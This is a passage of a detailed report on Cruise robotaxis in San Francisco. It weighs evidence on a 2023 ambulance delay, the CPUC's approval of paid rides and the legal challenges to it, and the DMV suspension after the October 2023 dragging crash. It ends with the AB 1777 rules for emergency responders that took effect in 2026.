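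The crew said they could not leave at first, while Cruise said the ambulance left immediately. The footage fits neither account well. The crew were wrong about the two blocked lanes, and the front car had gone by the time Davis was in the ambulance. But the ambulance took 90 seconds to leave, which is not "immediately" when a patient is bleeding heavily, and the remaining Cruise car was standing directly in front of the ambulance.

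News organizations also disagreed about when the 90 seconds began. The New York Times counted from when Davis was in the ambulance. According to Gizmodo, Cruise counted from when responders put him on a stretcher, so part of the 90 seconds would have been spent loading him. That would be closer to Lee's estimate that the Cruise car stayed there for around a minute after the loading. Either way, the cars cannot have delayed the ambulance by more than about 90 seconds at this stage, and the delay was probably shorter because a crew needs some time to secure a patient before driving off.

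Cruise's strongest argument is that the ambulance could have used the lane on the right. Silicon Republic noted that Forbes said it was unclear whether an ambulance would fit through as easily as a car. Lee had the same doubt. The second ambulance suggests that the lane was wide enough, although a vehicle parked close behind the Cruise car might have needed more room to pull out.

According to The San Francisco Standard, the ambulance did not try the right lane. Responders backed up the fire truck instead, and the ambulance went around the Cruise car on the left. The crew may have overlooked a quicker way out, but they would not have needed one if the car had moved when police tried to move it.

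The Cruise car therefore probably delayed the ambulance's departure by between a few seconds and a minute and a half. By the crew's account, the police car also had to move, and the fire truck was blocking the route the ambulance eventually took. The reporters' descriptions do not show how much of the wait each vehicle caused.

### Whether any delay changed the outcome

The paramedics argued that a badly injured patient needs to reach a hospital quickly to have the best chance of survival. This is a good reason to keep exits clear at every emergency, but it doesn't show that a minute's delay made a difference to Davis. The crew knew firsthand that they had waited, but they were less able to judge how the wait affected him, and the published excerpts from their reports give no medical evidence about that.

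Lee asked two emergency physicians, one in Northern Virginia and one in New York City, and both said a one-minute delay was unlikely to have made a difference to someone so badly hurt. Lee concluded that Cruise probably did not contribute to the death, "though we'll never know for sure". The doctors' views are the best medical opinion available on the case, but neither practiced in San Francisco, and they were judging a delay of only one minute. If the cars had also delayed the paramedics by several minutes on their way to the scene, the answer might be different.

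Davis survived for 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital, so arriving 90 seconds sooner would have given doctors about 5 to 8 percent more time with him. That could matter for some injuries, but only someone with his medical records could say whether it would have mattered for his. No autopsy finding, hospital review or independent investigation of the delay appears to be public.

The city agencies said that Nicholson had not attributed the death to Cruise, which is different from finding that the cars caused no delay or that the delay did no harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 563*, an entry in a public catalog of harms involving AI, goes further than the agencies' statement. Its heading ends with "Subsequent Reports Clear Cruise of Fault", and its editors write that city officials said the delay did not contribute to the death. The editors also treat the delay as a fact, although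 Cruise never accepted that there was one.

The OECD page has the opposite problem. Its title still describes the cars as "Contributing to Pedestrian Death", and an AI-generated explanation beneath it presents the blocked ambulance as a direct cause of harm. The only support for this is the opinion of the ambulance crew, who were wrong about how many lanes the cars were blocking.

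## What regulators did with the evidence

The CPUC voted 3–1 on August 10, 2023 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. The commissioners agreed with the city that robotaxis were creating hazards for firefighters. They approved the requests anyway because the companies had met the existing rules and, in the commissioners' view, the city's evidence did not justify a different decision.

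The vote was mainly about fares. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), both companies could already give free driverless rides in the city around the clock, so a vote against them would not have taken any cars off the street. The City of San Francisco later wrote that the approval would triple Cruise's mileage even if its fleet stayed the same size, because its hours of paid service rose from 8 to 24 a day. That estimate left out the roughly 100 cars Cruise was already running by day. But fares did give the companies a reason to add cars, and Vogt had told investors in July that Cruise's fleet would grow several times over within six months.

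### Why the CPUC approved the expansion

The commissioners decided the two requests in separate resolutions that share much of their text. In the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which covers Cruise, they wrote that driving over fire hoses and interfering with emergency scenes was "hazardous for first responders" and for the people they were helping. They also accepted that near misses could be early signs of more serious accidents.

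However, the CPUC's rules included no test that a company could fail because its cars had obstructed emergency responders. A 2020 CPUC decision requires a company to hold a DMV permit and submit a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders can contact the company and what it will do about hostile people near the car. The CPUC checked whether each plan was complete and reasonable. The decision set no standard for the cars' performance and did not make approval depend on their past record.

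The city had asked the CPUC to keep robotaxis out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleets grow only in fixed steps. The commissioners refused because the DMV decides whether the cars can drive safely, and it had already approved both companies for the whole city at all hours. But in the same resolution they wrote that "public safety is passenger safety and vice versa", which makes it harder to justify leaving public safety to the DMV.

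In May, the city sent the CPUC 18 of the fire department's reports with its comments on the draft resolution. In a brief response, the CPUC thanked the city but concluded that "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change the outcome. It wanted "rigorous, non-anecdotal" data, which it planned to obtain by rewriting its reporting requirements in a separate rulemaking.

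The CPUC could have required companies to report interference with firefighters but had not, which weakens this answer. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the commission mentioned no concrete plans for dealing with the problems.

The CPUC had better reasons for rejecting the city's claim that Cruise cars were in far more injury crashes than human drivers. The city calculated its rate from six months and about 790,000 miles of driving, then compared it with a national average per 100 million miles. With so few miles, one more crash would raise the rate by about 127 crashes per 100 million miles. The estimate appeared to rest on four crashes. Three happened with a safety driver in the car, and three involved another vehicle or a cyclist hitting the Cruise car from behind.

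But the CPUC was less strict with evidence that favored Cruise. It found that Cruise had a "good safety record", citing just five collisions under its driverless permit since June 2022, none with injuries. That record was short. An appendix to the resolution also describes a June 2022 crash involving a driverless Cruise car, after which people in both vehicles were treated for minor injuries. The CPUC may have left out this crash because it did not fall under that permit.

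Shiroma, who cast the only vote against, objected to both findings. She disagreed with the claim that the city's anecdotes were not robust enough, and called the conclusion about the companies' good safety record "short-sighted". She wanted to delay the vote until the commission had a better explanation of why the incidents kept happening.

The three commissioners in the majority, John Reynolds, Darcie Houck and the CPUC's president, Alice Reynolds, said that the companies had met the requirements. Houck also asked staff for a further report. In the agency's press release, CPUC (2023), John Reynolds acknowledged that there was not yet enough data to compare robotaxis with human drivers but said he believed robotaxis could make roads safer. Cruise's Prashanthi Raman called the vote a "historic industry milestone", according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco*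 (2023).

### The city's legal challenge

On August 16 the city asked the CPUC to suspend both approvals, and on September 11 it applied for a rehearing of each. Under state law, it had to show that the decisions were unlawful or erroneous. The City of San Francisco made three arguments:

- **An inadequate process.** The companies had applied by "advice letter", a quick procedure for requests that the CPUC does not expect to be controversial. It includes no evidentiary hearing. The city said the commissioners had never formally considered what they heard from the fire department on August 7.
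- **A neglected duty.** State law tells the CPUC to promote public safety. It knew of more than 50 incidents with first responders and had not required Cruise to prevent, track or report them.
- **No environmental review.** California requires agencies to study the likely environmental effects of many decisions before they make them. The CPUC had said in 2021 that the effects of robotaxis were "far too speculative" to study, and that it needed data from the service first. The city replied that the effects were now plain to see.

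The CPUC's own conduct gave the first argument some support. Its staff could have approved Cruise's request without a vote, but they sent it to the commissioners because it raised policy concerns. Staff had also ruled the city's formal protests invalid because they reopened questions the CPUC had settled and raised policy objections, so staff treated them as ordinary comments.

The CPUC denied a rehearing on Waymo on November 8, 2023, but changed what the resolution said about environmental review. Its *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024) recounts this history and rejects a similar challenge by Los Angeles to a later Waymo expansion. In that order, the CPUC explained that its rules allow advice letters wherever an earlier decision has authorized them, as the 2020 decision had. It also said Los Angeles had not identified any specific safety requirement that the CPUC had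 broken.

It is unclear whether the CPUC ever ruled on the requests to suspend the approvals, or on the rehearing application about Cruise. The Cruise application mattered much less in practice after October 24, 2023, when the DMV suspended the company's permits. Waymo could still charge for rides in the city, and the CPUC noted in October 2024 that no court had halted its work on autonomous vehicles.

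The city took the Waymo case to the state Court of Appeal in December 2023 and lost on January 14, 2025. According to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, an account of the ruling by the law firm Perkins Coie, the judges could overturn the CPUC only if "no reasonable person" could have reached its conclusions. They found it reasonable for the CPUC to concentrate on passengers and rely on the DMV for road safety, because the DMV knew far more about it. They also pointed out that nobody, including the city, had challenged the CPUC's 2020 decision at the time.

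The judges held that the small number of mostly minor incidents involving driverless Waymo cars could support finding that Waymo had a good safety record. Isolated traffic violations did not change this, since the CPUC denies permits only for "repeated or egregious" ones. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reported that the judges also rejected the city's estimate that self-driving cars crashed more often than human drivers, for much the same reasons the CPUC had given.

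The court ruled that the CPUC had acted within its powers, but did not decide whether approving the expansion was wise. The ruling concerned only Waymo, while most of the incidents in the log involved Cruise cars. The city's environmental claims went separately to the California Supreme Court, where they were still pending in October 2024.

### The fire truck collision and the cut in Cruise's fleet

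Cruise had several more problems in the week after the vote. On August 11, ten of its cars stalled in North Beach, a neighborhood with many narrow streets. The company first blamed overloaded phone networks at a music festival more than four miles away, then said a pedestrian had interfered. A few days later another car drove into wet concrete. By September the city had received more than 40 reports of incidents involving several Cruise cars at once, over half of them from August.

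On August 17 Nicholson criticized the vote again. "The decision permits industry expansion without solving any of the underlying problems," she said, according to Local News Matters. At about 10 that night, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided at an intersection while the truck was on its way to an emergency with its lights and siren on. An ambulance took the Cruise passenger, whose injuries were not severe, to a hospital.

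Cruise said its car had a green light (KQED, *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*) and that "several factors" had complicated the situation (Tech Brew, 2023). The green light is a weak defense because California drivers must yield to an emergency vehicle using its lights and siren.

The DMV announced on August 18 that it was investigating "recent concerning incidents" involving Cruise. The company would run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, half the numbers it had given the CPUC on August 7. Hull (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the reduction as an order that would last until the DMV had finished its investigation and Cruise had taken appropriate action. The DMV said in its statement that Cruise had "agreed" to the reduction, and the city called it voluntary.

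This was the closest any regulator came in 2023 to acting on the fire department's complaints, though the DMV did not mention the log. The city objected that nobody had explained what Cruise had to do to bring the cars back. A Cruise spokesperson said the company "positively impacts overall road safety" and would give the DMV any data it needed, according to Highways News' *San Francisco*.

### Why the DMV suspended Cruise

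The suspension came after a much more serious accident. At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market streets and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her. After stopping, it tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met DMV and highway patrol officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13.

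In its October 24 order, the California DMV gave two reasons for suspending Cruise's permit to run a commercial service. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation, because one had moved with a person beneath it, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by leaving out that movement. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing the same day. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds only the corresponding rules for testing.

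Neither document mentions the fire department's reports, the August 17 collision or the August 14 ambulance dispute. The suspension was therefore not a finding that the log was accurate or that blocking firefighters made a robotaxi unsafe. The log may have made officials more wary of Cruise, but the DMV did not rely on it.

The DMV's suspension automatically ended Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars, because the CPUC requires a valid DMV permit. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the suspension and again asked the CPUC to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion.

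The CPUC then opened its own case about what Cruise had disclosed, which also concerned the October crash and not the log. In the *Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC to Show Cause* (2023), Shiroma and Mason wrote that a Cruise employee had phoned the agency on October 3 and described the crash without mentioning the dragging. Staff did not get the full video until October 19. Cruise had published a blog post saying it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. Shiroma and Mason called this misleading. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the case in 2024, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

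### Which of the city's demands became rules

California lawmakers took up several of the fire department's complaints in AB 1777, a 2024 law. The DMV announced regulations to implement it on April 28, 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The law requires each company to run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. It also requires every car to have a two-way voice device so that responders nearby can talk to a remote operator (California Legislature, bill summary). The regulations add a time limit for answering (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies must also support training for first responders and explain in a written plan how to remove a car from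 the road (the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

| What the city wanted in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cars that obey responders immediately | Since July 2026, companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds |
| Cars that stay out of emergency scenes | Since July 2026, officials can send a geofence, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area |
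| A way to cite driverless cars for moving violations | Since July 2026, police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" |
| Public data on interference | The CPUC promised better reporting in 2023 and was considering new robotaxi rules in 2026 |
| Expansion in steps, depending on performance | The CPUC refused in August 2023 |

The 30-second rule limits how long responders wait for an answer, and it is a large improvement on the long waits of the December 2025 blackout. But it sets no limit on how long the car takes to move, and in several log entries an adviser answered but could not move the car.

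Geofences have a similar limit. They can keep additional robotaxis from driving into a fire scene, which was the problem on Hayes Street in January 2023. They help less with a car already there when the first engine arrives, and they can't move one that has stalled. They cover the streets an engine takes to the emergency only if officials include them. During the blackout, the city's electronic messages did not keep a Waymo car from blocking a fire unit near Grant Avenue.

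The notices close the gap on moving violations, which the CPUC had not addressed. The CPUC said in its 2023 resolutions that local police could enforce traffic law, and Waymo argued the same in its reply to the city, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). Cruise was more careful and said only that local officials could cite its cars for non-moving violations.

An officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law can now issue a notice that identifies the alleged violation and its date, time and place, according to the summary of AB 1777 published by CalMatters. The notice goes to the company but carries no fine under AB 1777, so the main threat is still that the DMV will restrict or suspend the company's permit.

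The CPUC has moved more slowly. It began work on new reporting requirements in May 2023, before the vote, and opened a broader rulemaking on robotaxi service in August 2025. In January 2026 Mason was still asking the parties preliminary questions. SFMTA (2026) replied that the city was studying how the cars had failed in the blackout and offered to share its findings.

San Francisco has also continued to ask for more control over autonomous vehicles. According to SFCTA's *AV Permitting Framework Report* (2025), the Board of Supervisors adopted a policy in December 2022 calling for open data and local authority over them. In its Cruise resolution, the CPUC had ruled out handing its authority over passenger service to cities "through its rulemaking or otherwise".

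Three years after the vote, the CPUC was still using the procedure that San Francisco had challenged. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that commission staff approved an updated passenger safety plan from Waymo by advice letter on August 14, 2026, under the same 2020 decision.
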